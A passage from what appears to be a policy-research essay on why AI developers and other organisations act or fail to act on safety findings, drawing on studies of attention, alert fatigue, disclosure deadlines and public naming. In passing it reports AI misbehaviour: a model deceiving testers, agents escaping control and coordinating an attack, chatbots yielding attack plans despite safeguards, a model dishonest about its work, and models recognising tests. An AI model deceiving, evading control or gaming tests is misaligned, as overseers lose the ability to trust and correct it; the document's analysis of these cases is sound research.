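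Legislators can also make it easier for victims to prove their case after an AI system has harmed them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes European reforms and proposals that would do this, including an AI liability directive that the European Union never adopted. Under some of them, a court would presume that an AI system was defective unless the developer showed otherwise. Such a rule does not stop a release, but it raises the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for.

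Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance falls between the two. The developer of a potentially dangerous system could deploy it only with an insurance policy or enough capital of its own to cover the risk, so it would usually have to persuade an insurer that the system was safe. The insurer would face the same problem of estimating rare harms, but it would lose money if it were too optimistic. Trout, who works in the AI insurance business, warns that insurers sometimes set prices too low to win customers, and that an insured developer has less reason to be careful. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

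## Limited attention, ambiguity and habituation in organisations

The decision model assumes that managers read each finding, understand it and let it influence their decisions. In practice, they may never hear of a finding, or they may interpret it to fit what they already believe. They may also have grown used to similar findings, or want the finding mainly as a way to reassure the public. Any of these explanations can fit almost any case in hindsight, so each is useful only if some possible evidence would count against it.

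### Attention

Ocasio (1997) argues in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that a company's behaviour depends on where its decision-makers direct their attention. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1947 that people can consider only some of their options and that organisations influence which ones. Joseph et al. (2024) describe Ocasio's version as influential in strategy research in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*.

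Ocasio argues that people can focus on only a few issues at a time, that their situation largely determines which ones, and that a company creates that situation through its rules, meetings and reports. To show how strongly situations affect behaviour, he cites field experiments in which people littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and even less when a single piece of litter reminded them of the norm against littering.

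A meeting's location, length and agenda affect what participants notice. For example, managers who meet in a factory will probably talk about production. Suppose a committee at an AI company meets to review a new model, and the agenda lists tests for weapons and cyberattacks. If a university published a bias audit of the previous version earlier that week, the committee may never discuss it, even though nobody decided to ignore it.

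People also need an answer, meaning a plan or procedure they already know how to use. A security team that hears of leaked customer records can follow its usual steps for closing a leak. It probably has no such steps for a report that lonely users are becoming dependent on a chatbot. This may be one reason the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied accepted reports of improper data access more readily than reports of jailbreaks.

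The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fits an explanation based on limited attention, because news of the agents' message board never reached the OpenAI leaders who needed it. But inattention does not explain why executives who had answered two employees' warnings still prioritised the schedule, or why British police chiefs abandoned the higher threshold for their face search even though they knew about the bias.

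Ocasio's definition of attention includes interpreting an issue and spending time on it, so a defender of the theory could reply that these people noticed the problem but focused their effort elsewhere. But then almost any inaction counts as inattention, and no case could count against the theory. A testable version would predict that a company will respond to an old finding once it reaches the people who decide and they have time to discuss it, even without new evidence or incentives. If they discuss it properly and still change nothing, something other than inattention is stopping them.

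### Evidence from doctors' alerts

Medicine provides better measurements. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City responded to electronic alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

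"Alert fatigue" can mean either cognitive overload, where a clinician has too much information to sort through, or desensitisation, where a clinician responds to a new alert at first and then gradually stops.

The results mostly fit the overload explanation. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, similar clinicians with four would accept about 14%, and those with five about 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, so being busy does not seem to explain the lower acceptance.

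The evidence for desensitisation was weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them. That was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by then. However, six reminders are too few to be conclusive. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

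The 30% and 10% come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they don't show that the same clinician would accept more reminders after getting fewer. Low acceptance could also cause the repeats, if the software brings back reminders that a clinician has rejected. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with overload. The researchers suspect this is due to an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take.

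Other evidence makes a causal effect more plausible. In a randomised trial of public-health messages, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, each extra message a week cut the odds that people remembered the content by 41%. In another study, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them, often because staff faced so many false or useless alarms.

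These numbers probably do not apply to evaluation reports. The Belfer Center's 1,120 findings over 42 months come to about 27 a month for the whole industry. About four of those were serious (179 in total), and a clinician in New York got four reminders from just one or two patients. Doctors also respond alone, often within seconds, whereas an AI company can pay people to read reports all day.

Overload seems more likely among on-call staff who sort automated security alerts, like those who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's hacking test could continue. It may also affect a chief executive who hears about dozens of problems a week and only a few AI findings. The medical evidence on timing and relevance may carry over best. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened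 a patient's chart for another reason. A finding that arrives the week after a launch has a similar problem.

### Ambiguity

Two managers can read the same report carefully and still disagree about what it means. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after a drawing that can be seen as either animal.

Many evaluation results take the form "the model does x under conditions y". People who already worried about x see proof that the model can do it, while those who did not worry cite y and object that the testers told the model to misbehave. In Apollo Research's test of an early Claude Opus 4, x was deception, and y was a strongly worded goal in a situation where deception would help. Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple. A more capable model can do more things of every kind, including harmful ones, so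 x need not be alarming in itself. But people also give models strange instructions in ordinary use, so y is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

Careful managers can disagree in this way. Suppose two managers both start with a 20% estimate that a model is flawed, meaning that it would deceive ordinary customers. The model then deceives testers who gave it a strongly worded goal. The first manager believes that 80% of flawed models would do this but only 10% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the manager's estimate rises to 67%. The second agrees about flawed models but thinks the instructions would push 70% of sound models into deception too, so the ratio is 1.14 and the estimate rises only to 22%. If a second, independent test gives the same result, their estimates become 94% and 25%. The gap widens with more evidence because the managers still disagree about how sound models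 behave.

People can dispute good results in the same way. A test covers only the prompts that the testers tried, and any conclusion about other prompts depends on an assumption about how models work. A clean result will reassure a manager who expects a model to behave similarly on similar prompts, but not one who suspects that the model can recognise a test. Testing a thousand more prompts of the same sort won't reassure the second manager either.

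The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) found that four leading chatbots had provided information that could help someone plan an attack, although their safeguards had intervened. News organisations described this finding differently. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, presented it as a failure of the safeguards, while ABC News' milder headline, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), did not call them a failure.

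GAO and one of the companies disagreed more clearly. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the company told GAO about a third of its chatbot's answers were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said this was "almost showing off their safeguards". He concluded that the safeguards "didn't work", because GAO had got the information it wanted.

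Both can be right, because the company was describing what its chatbot usually did and Walsh was describing what a determined user could get from it. Neither statement shows how much easier the chatbots would make a real attack, which GAO's readers also need to know because the information itself was not new. Leicht recommends that evaluators explain more directly how much harm a model would add.

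Ambiguity can't fully explain inaction. The British police had a fairly clear result and acted on it only briefly, while Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025 in response to unclear results. Ambiguity probably prevents action mostly when nobody has decided beforehand what to do about an unclear result, and the vague wording of many safety frameworks allows organisations to leave this undecided.

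Calling a test artificial can also be an excuse for dismissing failures. A developer that dismisses failures in artificial tests should give equally little weight to good scores in them. If it accepts only the good scores, its interests explain that choice better than any theory of how models work.

### Habituation

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how engineers had come to accept damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had expected no damage, but engineers found some after earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttles kept flying. Each safe return made some damage seem normal, and the engineers then compared worse damage with this new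 standard instead of the original one. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

Normalisation differs from desensitisation because the engineers kept examining the seals but came to accept more damage. The medical study of new reminders is therefore weak evidence for or against Vaughan's explanation.

Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of these incidents came before July and did no harm, staff might easily have regarded the next one as routine. Normalisation explains much less if most came later, or if different teams saw them and never told each other. The best evidence for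 it would be messages in which staff accepted one escape and later cited it to justify accepting a worse one.

Leicht similarly argues that in public policy, evaluations without consequences make later ones less influential. If evaluators publish an alarming result but the company releases the model anyway and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the result as a false alarm. Leicht expected them to use o1 this way. He thinks evaluators are partly responsible. If their results show serious danger now, they should be calling for companies to stop. If the results mainly show where the technology is heading, which was his own view at the time, dramatic publicity about the current model will make people discount later warnings.

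People who reason this way give too much weight to a harmless release. If a flaw gives each release a 5% chance of causing serious harm, ten releases in a row will still cause none about 60% of the time. Leicht proposes that evaluators, or a neutral body, attach a recommendation to each result, ranging from no release to release without limits, and say whether the result concerns the present model or future ones. This would let outsiders check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

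Leicht offers an argument without measurements. If he is right, responses should weaken as ignored findings accumulate, but the events of 2026 do not obviously fit this. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models more that year than in 2025, after several years of findings without visible consequences. However, they were mostly reacting to their own tests and incidents, and their models had become more dangerous, so published findings may still have lost influence.

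Routine publication also builds a record that legislators and courts can use years later, and this benefit may outweigh the harm Leicht describes. A company will find it harder to argue that an accident was unforeseeable if somebody had already published the flaw that caused it. California makes this kind of argument when it calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. They too cited documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements about the dangers.

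Both lawsuits date from November 2026, so it is too early to say whether courts will accept the argument. They are better evidence for the value of incident reports and company statements than for that of outside evaluations, which neither California's introduction nor Swenson's account mentions as a basis for the claims. If companies learn that courts will use their warnings against them, they may publish fewer.

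### Findings as reassurance

A company or government can use a finding without letting it decide anything. Carol Weiss, who wrote about the role of research in American public policy, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) draws on her work to describe three broad kinds of use:

- Instrumental use applies research directly to a problem, as when Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 after poor test results.
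- Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem. After *Gender Shades*, for example, a buyer of face-analysis software might ask for separate error rates for darker-skinned women.
- Tactical use serves some other purpose, such as deflecting criticism of a decision that an organisation has already made.

Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, somebody must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must be clear, well supported and relevant, reach that person in time, and not conflict with strong political interests. Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4 met most of these conditions. A finding about a model already on sale usually doesn't meet them, because the company has already decided to release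 the model and any change may cost it money.

If what Weiss wrote about social science in government also applies here, the Belfer Center's low response rate may be ordinary for research and need no special explanation. But a test that identifies a dangerous fault in a named product is more like a report of faulty brakes than a study of poverty, and people reasonably expect the manufacturer to respond to it.

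Weiss considered conceptual use much more common. Conaway recalls Weiss's earlier argument that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves. A count of company responses would miss this influence. But conceptual use is hard to disprove, since it can take decades and leave no citation. If regulators and buyers were still asking the same questions years after a series of findings, that would be evidence against it. Weiss also warned that mistaken or sensational ideas can spread the same way as sound ones.

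Critics of AI companies are concerned that safety practices can be used tactically. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that people came to accept companies' safety claims because of the practices built around alignment training and red-teaming, not because these methods can deliver the promised safety. Companies train a model on people's judgements of good and bad answers, look for remaining faults, and train it again. But those judgements are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and no team can try every input. Even in ordinary software, 30 independent yes-or-no choices create more than a billion possible paths. Spelda and Stritecky think companies cover these shortcomings with routines and announcements that make their commercial development of AI look safe.

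Spelda and Stritecky make a strong case that testing cannot guarantee safety, but a weaker one about what companies do with the results. Red-teaming can find faults worth fixing even if it never finds them all. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain if the company's tests were only for show. The HireVue audit, whose scope HireVue set itself, fits that description better.

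An adverse finding can also serve as reassurance. One company counted its chatbot's refusals in GAO's test and used them as evidence that its safeguards worked. Leicht adds that alarming capability results can help a developer by suggesting that its product is powerful.

To check the charge that a test was for show, outsiders would need to know what the company would have done if the result had been different. If the company set the launch date before the test and no result would have changed that date, the test was probably for show, at least for the launch decision. If the company named a result that would stop the launch, got that result and stopped, the charge is false in that case.

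### The tenth report of the same flaw

Reports that chatbots help people plan violence are accumulating. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) described an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in March. In April, SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. FedScoop reports that all four companies said their products had improved since GAO's test. These were different tests of somewhat different flaws, so they do not show whether repetition made the companies more or less responsive.

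Suppose nine reports have described the same flaw, which is still there, and someone publishes a tenth. In the decision model, the tenth report matters only if it adds enough new evidence or the costs have changed. The other explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens after the tenth report | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attention | Nothing, unless the report reaches the people who decide when they can discuss it | They discuss it at length and change nothing |
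| Overload | A weaker response than to the first, especially if many other reports arrive at the same time | Fewer and more relevant reports get no better response |
| Ambiguity | Worried and unworried readers both feel confirmed | Everyone agrees on what it means, but nobody acts |
| Habituation | Managers treat the flaw as normal and would react only to something worse | The response grows although the flaw, the costs and the outside pressure are the same |
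| A record for later use | The company does nothing now, but a court or legislature eventually cites the series | Courts and legislators rely only on accidents and company statements |
| Conceptual use | Buyers and regulators start asking about the flaw in other products | Their questions stay the same for years |
| Tactical use | The company cites its testing as proof that it takes the flaw seriously, and releases on schedule | The company delays because of a result that it named in advance |

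Most of these explanations predict that the company will do nothing at first, so its inaction after a tenth report is poor evidence for any one of them. The testers can learn more by changing what they report, or when and to whom. If the company acts when they send the same results to its release committee a month before a launch, the earlier reports probably failed to get attention. If it acts only when they remove the instructions that critics objected to, ambiguity is a better explanation. If neither change works but the company fixes the flaw after a lawsuit, the cost of inaction probably mattered more than how anyone had read the earlier reports.

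## Experiments on what makes officials and firms act on evidence

Researchers have studied how city officials, mayors, legislators and several kinds of companies respond to information, but they have rarely used findings about AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign information at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the information. In a natural experiment, a rule or an event separates people or firms that were otherwise similar. Both methods give better evidence of cause and effect than case histories do, but their settings can differ greatly from an AI company's decision to release a model.

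### City officials and their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied officials who had good reason to use a result because they had helped produce it. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve government messages. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an overdue traffic fine and others a simpler version, then compared how many paid within three months. Across the trials, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%. The new messages cost little, and most legal and political objections had come up before the trials began.

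Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking the city departments whether they had reused a tested message. The departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities reused 30% of the messages that had a clear positive effect and 25% of the rest. The rate rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but with only 73 trials that difference could be due to chance.

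A much better predictor was whether the city already sent a message of that kind. When a trial reworded an existing letter, the city adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. When a trial introduced a message that the city had never sent, the city kept it in only 6 of 52. The gap is 55 percentage points. The researchers had asked 118 people, more than half of them academics, to forecast the results, and on average they expected a gap of 11 points.

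DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A department that regularly sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so changing the text takes little effort. After a trial of a new message, somebody has to decide to send it again and find people to do the work, and usually nobody did. The gap was nearly the same for online messages and also appeared between trials in the same city, so neither postage costs nor differences in how well cities are run explain it. In 15 cases staff said they remembered the result, sometimes years later, and in 14 of those they were right, so forgetting is not a good explanation either.

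Evidence seemed to influence cities' decisions where a routine already existed. Cities adopted 9 of the 10 reworded letters that had clearly worked, and 5 of the 11 that had not. Among new messages, cities kept only 1 of 23 clear successes, judging by the published percentages. They dropped two new messages that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers then surveyed staff about 25 trials in which a city had not adopted a successful message, and also surveyed 45 officials from elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. These opinions are consistent with the adoption figures, though officials may prefer to blame their superiors.

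The messages had some less direct influence. After 22% of the trials, officials said the work had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials, and this was more common when the original result was clear. This looks like the conceptual use Carol Weiss described, though the researchers treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

The researchers did not randomly assign which trials involved an existing letter, so the main result is only a correlation, though a strong one. Departments that write to residents regularly may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The comparison with AI also needs care, since a simpler letter about a traffic fine puts no one's revenue at risk. Yet cities kept fewer than a third of the changes that clearly worked, even though they had asked for the tests and had no commercial reason to resist the results. A poor response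 to outside findings about AI models would therefore be unsurprising even if the companies had nothing to lose by acting.

At an AI company, the closest equivalent to an existing letter is probably the set of tests it already runs on every new model version. A developer could add an outsider's jailbreak to that set without creating a new process. If the finding calls for a kind of review the company has never done, someone first has to set that review up.

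### Mayors and legislators

The American officials had all taken part in the research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether leaders would act on research by other people. The researchers worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. An instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, explained which wording worked, and handed out a short summary with references.

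Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group without an invitation, 31.7% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data fit anything from almost no effect to about 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the estimate amounts to about four more municipalities sending reminders for every 100 mayors invited. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the interviewers what the interviewers wanted to hear.

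The session had a trusted host, a cheap remedy with a template to copy, and an audience that could order the change, all of which might have helped. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these features from the effect of the research itself. Some mayors may just have learned that such letters exist, and a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The mayors also heard about an easy way to collect more money. An AI evaluator usually has less welcome news for a developer, namely that its product has a fault.

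DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data to see whether an existing routine mattered there too. In one model, the session persuaded about 42% of those already sending a letter to adopt all the recommended wording, compared with 3% of the rest. But the 42% has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a model without this difference fits the data at least as well, so the reanalysis only weakly supports the pattern in the American cities.

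In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how much officials learn from stronger evidence. They asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, then showed many of them the result of one study. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than statistical theory suggests. The study from Colombia had a sample 10.9 times as large as the one from Jamaica, so under simple assumptions officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. If managers at AI companies react similarly, an evaluator who runs ten times as many prompts will gain some credibility, but much less than the extra data justify.

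Only one of these experiments concerned AI, and it tried to get legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six versions of the message (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some legislators got a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Others got expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group got a description of the think tank instead. Every email also invited the recipient to an online seminar about AI.

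The stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking on the material, or registering for or attending the seminar. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of the comparison group had responded, 13% of the story group would have. Stories about ethical and social harm attracted as much interest as those about the economy or competition with China. The experiment supports including a concrete case in a report to legislators. But a click commits a legislator to nothing, and the experiment provides no evidence that either format leads to a law, let alone to a company delaying a model.

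Schiff and Schiff also found much more engagement in legislatures with more staff and resources. Staffing was not randomly assigned, so this is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because someone needs time to open the email.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security has the most developed routine for turning an outsider's finding into a repair. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, which reproduces it, writes a patch and sends the patch to users. The researcher publishes the details on a date set in advance, even if there is no patch. Publishing immediately would help attackers before users could protect themselves, while keeping the flaw secret indefinitely would let the vendor put off the repair. A fixed date also saves the researcher from negotiating over every report.

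Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. According to Schoen (2022), the team reported 376 flaws under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. When Schoen wrote, vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%) and declined to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, including 3 whose deadline had not yet passed. Microsoft and Apple received almost half of the reports.

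That is a very different record from the Belfer Center's 14% for serious findings about frontier models, but it does not show how much the deadline contributed, because Schoen's figures include no vendors without one. The difference may also arise because large software companies have teams whose job is to patch flaws, and because a report from Project Zero is likely to be technically sound. Schoen warns that changes in what Project Zero chooses to investigate could affect the figures as much as changes in vendors' behaviour.

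A further problem with an early comparison over time is that it left out slow repairs of recently reported flaws. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 repaired flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since 1 October 2014. Google thought that deadlines appeared to be working. But the post came out in February 2015, so the second group covers less than five months. A flaw reported in December could be counted only if its vendor fixed it quickly, so part of the rise from 85% to 95% would have appeared even if vendors had not changed.

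Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to measure the effect of disclosure directly and concluded that vendors release patches sooner when a flaw is public. Their data, which cover flaws from 2001 to 2003, are hard to interpret. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the same data and found that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer. One possible reason is that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first.

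The blog then used a statistical model to allow for severity and other differences, and concluded that patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private. That seems backwards, because the model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so its figure of 1.35 for private disclosure means that they arrived faster. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply faster patches under private disclosure in 2001 and 2002, but slower ones in 2003. The blog rates the model's quality as very poor. This reanalysis shows that the answer depends heavily on how an analyst adjusts for the choice between private and public reporting, but it does not refute Arora and his co-authors.

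Project Zero has since changed its rules, with the stated goals of thorough patches and wider installation as well as speed. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which the team would normally wait the full 90 days before publishing, even if a patch came out earlier. If a vendor's fix was incomplete, the team would add the details to the original report, which might already be public, and would not grant a new deadline. That gives vendors a reason to avoid the kind of narrow fix that Google seems to have made to its image search.

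Willis (2025) announced another trial in July 2025. Project Zero would publish the vendor, the affected product, and the report and deadline dates within about a week of reporting a flaw. Vendors would still have 90 days to fix the flaw, and if they met that deadline, users would have another 30 days to install the fix. Because the trial brings public pressure forward without changing the deadline, it could help show whether earlier naming speeds up repairs. Comparing repair times before and after July 2025 would give suggestive evidence, but randomly choosing which vendors to name early would be much better.

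### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The effect of naming a company is clearer in workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and the releases went to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first. Comparing what happened around each of them afterwards should therefore show the effect of the publicity.

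Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff and found that a press release led other workplaces to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to Safety+Health, the effect covered nearby employers in the same industry as well as the offender.

In an appendix, Johnson discusses a problem with the compliance data. Researchers see a workplace's violations only if OSHA inspects it, and a press release might affect which workplaces OSHA inspects. If inspectors visited safer sites after a press release, compliance would appear to improve even if no workplace had changed. The drop in injuries makes this less worrying. The figure of 210 also depends on how much a single inspection achieves, so it reflects the weakness of inspections as much as the power of publicity.

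Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers have a stake in the safety of their own workplace, and they can complain, organise or leave. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect today, although employees now also publicise bad practices on social media. Skilled staff at an AI company could put similar pressure on their managers, but most of the people an unsafe model might harm do not work there.

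The regulator also had legal powers, so other employers who read about the fine could expect one too. A university that names an AI developer cannot fine anyone. *Gender Shades*, which named three companies, was closer to an AI evaluation in this respect, but it had no first test of unnamed companies for comparison.

Johnson's result shows that counts of company responses can miss some effects of a published finding. If naming one employer mainly changes what others do, a finding about one developer's model might lead a competitor to test its own product and quietly fix it. The Belfer Center's count would not include that fix. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI, and it would be hard to measure because there are only a few frontier developers and they also react to one another in many other ways.

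### Restaurant grades

For years the standard example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 for display in restaurant windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5% and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Clean restaurants seemed to attract more customers because of the grades, which gave the others a reason to improve.

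*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the apparent effect of grading on admissions disappeared with better data and methods. In the years before the grades were introduced, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Illness then dropped sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same "effect".

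They also found that a few outbreaks accounted for most of the admissions, so researchers who studied only a few years could easily mistake the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. Improved methods avoided this error but could no longer detect even a fairly large effect. Their work therefore leaves open whether grades prevent some illness.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is more convincing because those counties had been through the same outbreak. It could still miss a real effect if the grades also led restaurants just outside the county to clean up. On current evidence, the 20% figure is not a good reason to expect a simple grade to make AI products safer.

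A later study in San Francisco gives some support for grades, though for a different outcome. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began to show official hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added a warning that appeared only for restaurants with poor conditions and serious violations, and intentions fell by another 9%. Restaurants that got a warning also became less likely to get a second one.

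Part of the advantage may come from where people saw the information. Someone who sees a warning on Yelp is already choosing a restaurant and can easily pick another. A hospital choosing a sepsis model or a company choosing a chatbot has fewer alternatives and may have signed a long contract.

Grades can also become less informative. The Transparency Policy Project reports evidence that restaurant inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. AI safety grades would face at least as much pressure, because the tests are less settled than kitchen inspections and a developer can train a model to score well on them. The Future of Life Institute already gives AI companies letter grades, but there is no comparable experiment on whether those grades affect what companies do.

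### Which features of a report have support

Most of these studies tested several features together. OSHA's press releases, for example, combined a company's name, a fine, an official source and local coverage. The table separates the features as far as the evidence allows.

| Feature | Most relevant evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | OSHA press releases | A causal effect, mostly on other workplaces, with a fine behind it |
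| Deadline | Project Zero | A high repair rate, but no comparison group |
| Simple grade or warning | Los Angeles and Yelp | A disputed effect on illness, and quasi-experimental evidence that customers turn away |
| Specific remedy | Brazilian tax letters | A causal effect of the whole session, with the remedy untested by itself |
| Recipient able to act | Brazilian mayors and American cities | Untested by itself, because the Brazilian session was for people with power to act |
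| Channel already in use | American city letters | A strong correlation |
| Local press | OSHA press releases | Untested apart from the naming |

In the American data, cities adopted 33% of the messages when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, compared with 19% when all of those staff had left. This is only weak evidence that the recipient matters, because the difference could be due to chance and the staff who stayed did not necessarily have authority. It is still a reason for an evaluator to find out who will be responsible for a result after the launch.

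For evaluators, using an existing channel and naming a target look most promising. The first has the largest association with action, and the second has the best causal evidence from firms. The evidence for deadlines is weaker than their reputation in computer security suggests, but a deadline is easy to set and at least gives outsiders a date after which they can say that a company has not answered. Including a story also takes little effort. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, stories worked about as well as expert information, so evaluators need not replace their figures with stories.

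A direct trial with AI findings is possible but would need a large sample. If adding a deadline to half of the reports doubled the rate of documented responses from 14% to 28%, researchers would need about 130 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Belfer Center found only 179 serious findings in three and a half years, and most new ones would go to the same few developers, whose answers to different reports are not independent. A trial among the hundreds of smaller companies that sell AI products would be easier, though its results might not apply to frontier developers.

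### Why a patch is easier to get than a cancelled release

Even a well-designed report may fail if acting on it requires too large a change. A software patch is usually a small change. An engineer finds and fixes the faulty code, then reruns the original attack to check that it no longer works. The company sends out the patch through its usual update system, and the product stays on sale. If the patch causes a new problem, the company can send another.

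Executives who cancel a release give up the whole product because of one part of its behaviour. Customers lose the useful features along with the dangerous one, and the company loses the expected income. Engineers may also have no single fault to remove, since nobody can point to the line of code that made GPT-6.1 Astra less honest about its work. A retrained model that passes the same test may still behave badly in situations the test did not cover, so executives can't easily tell how long the delay will last or what would count as the end of it.

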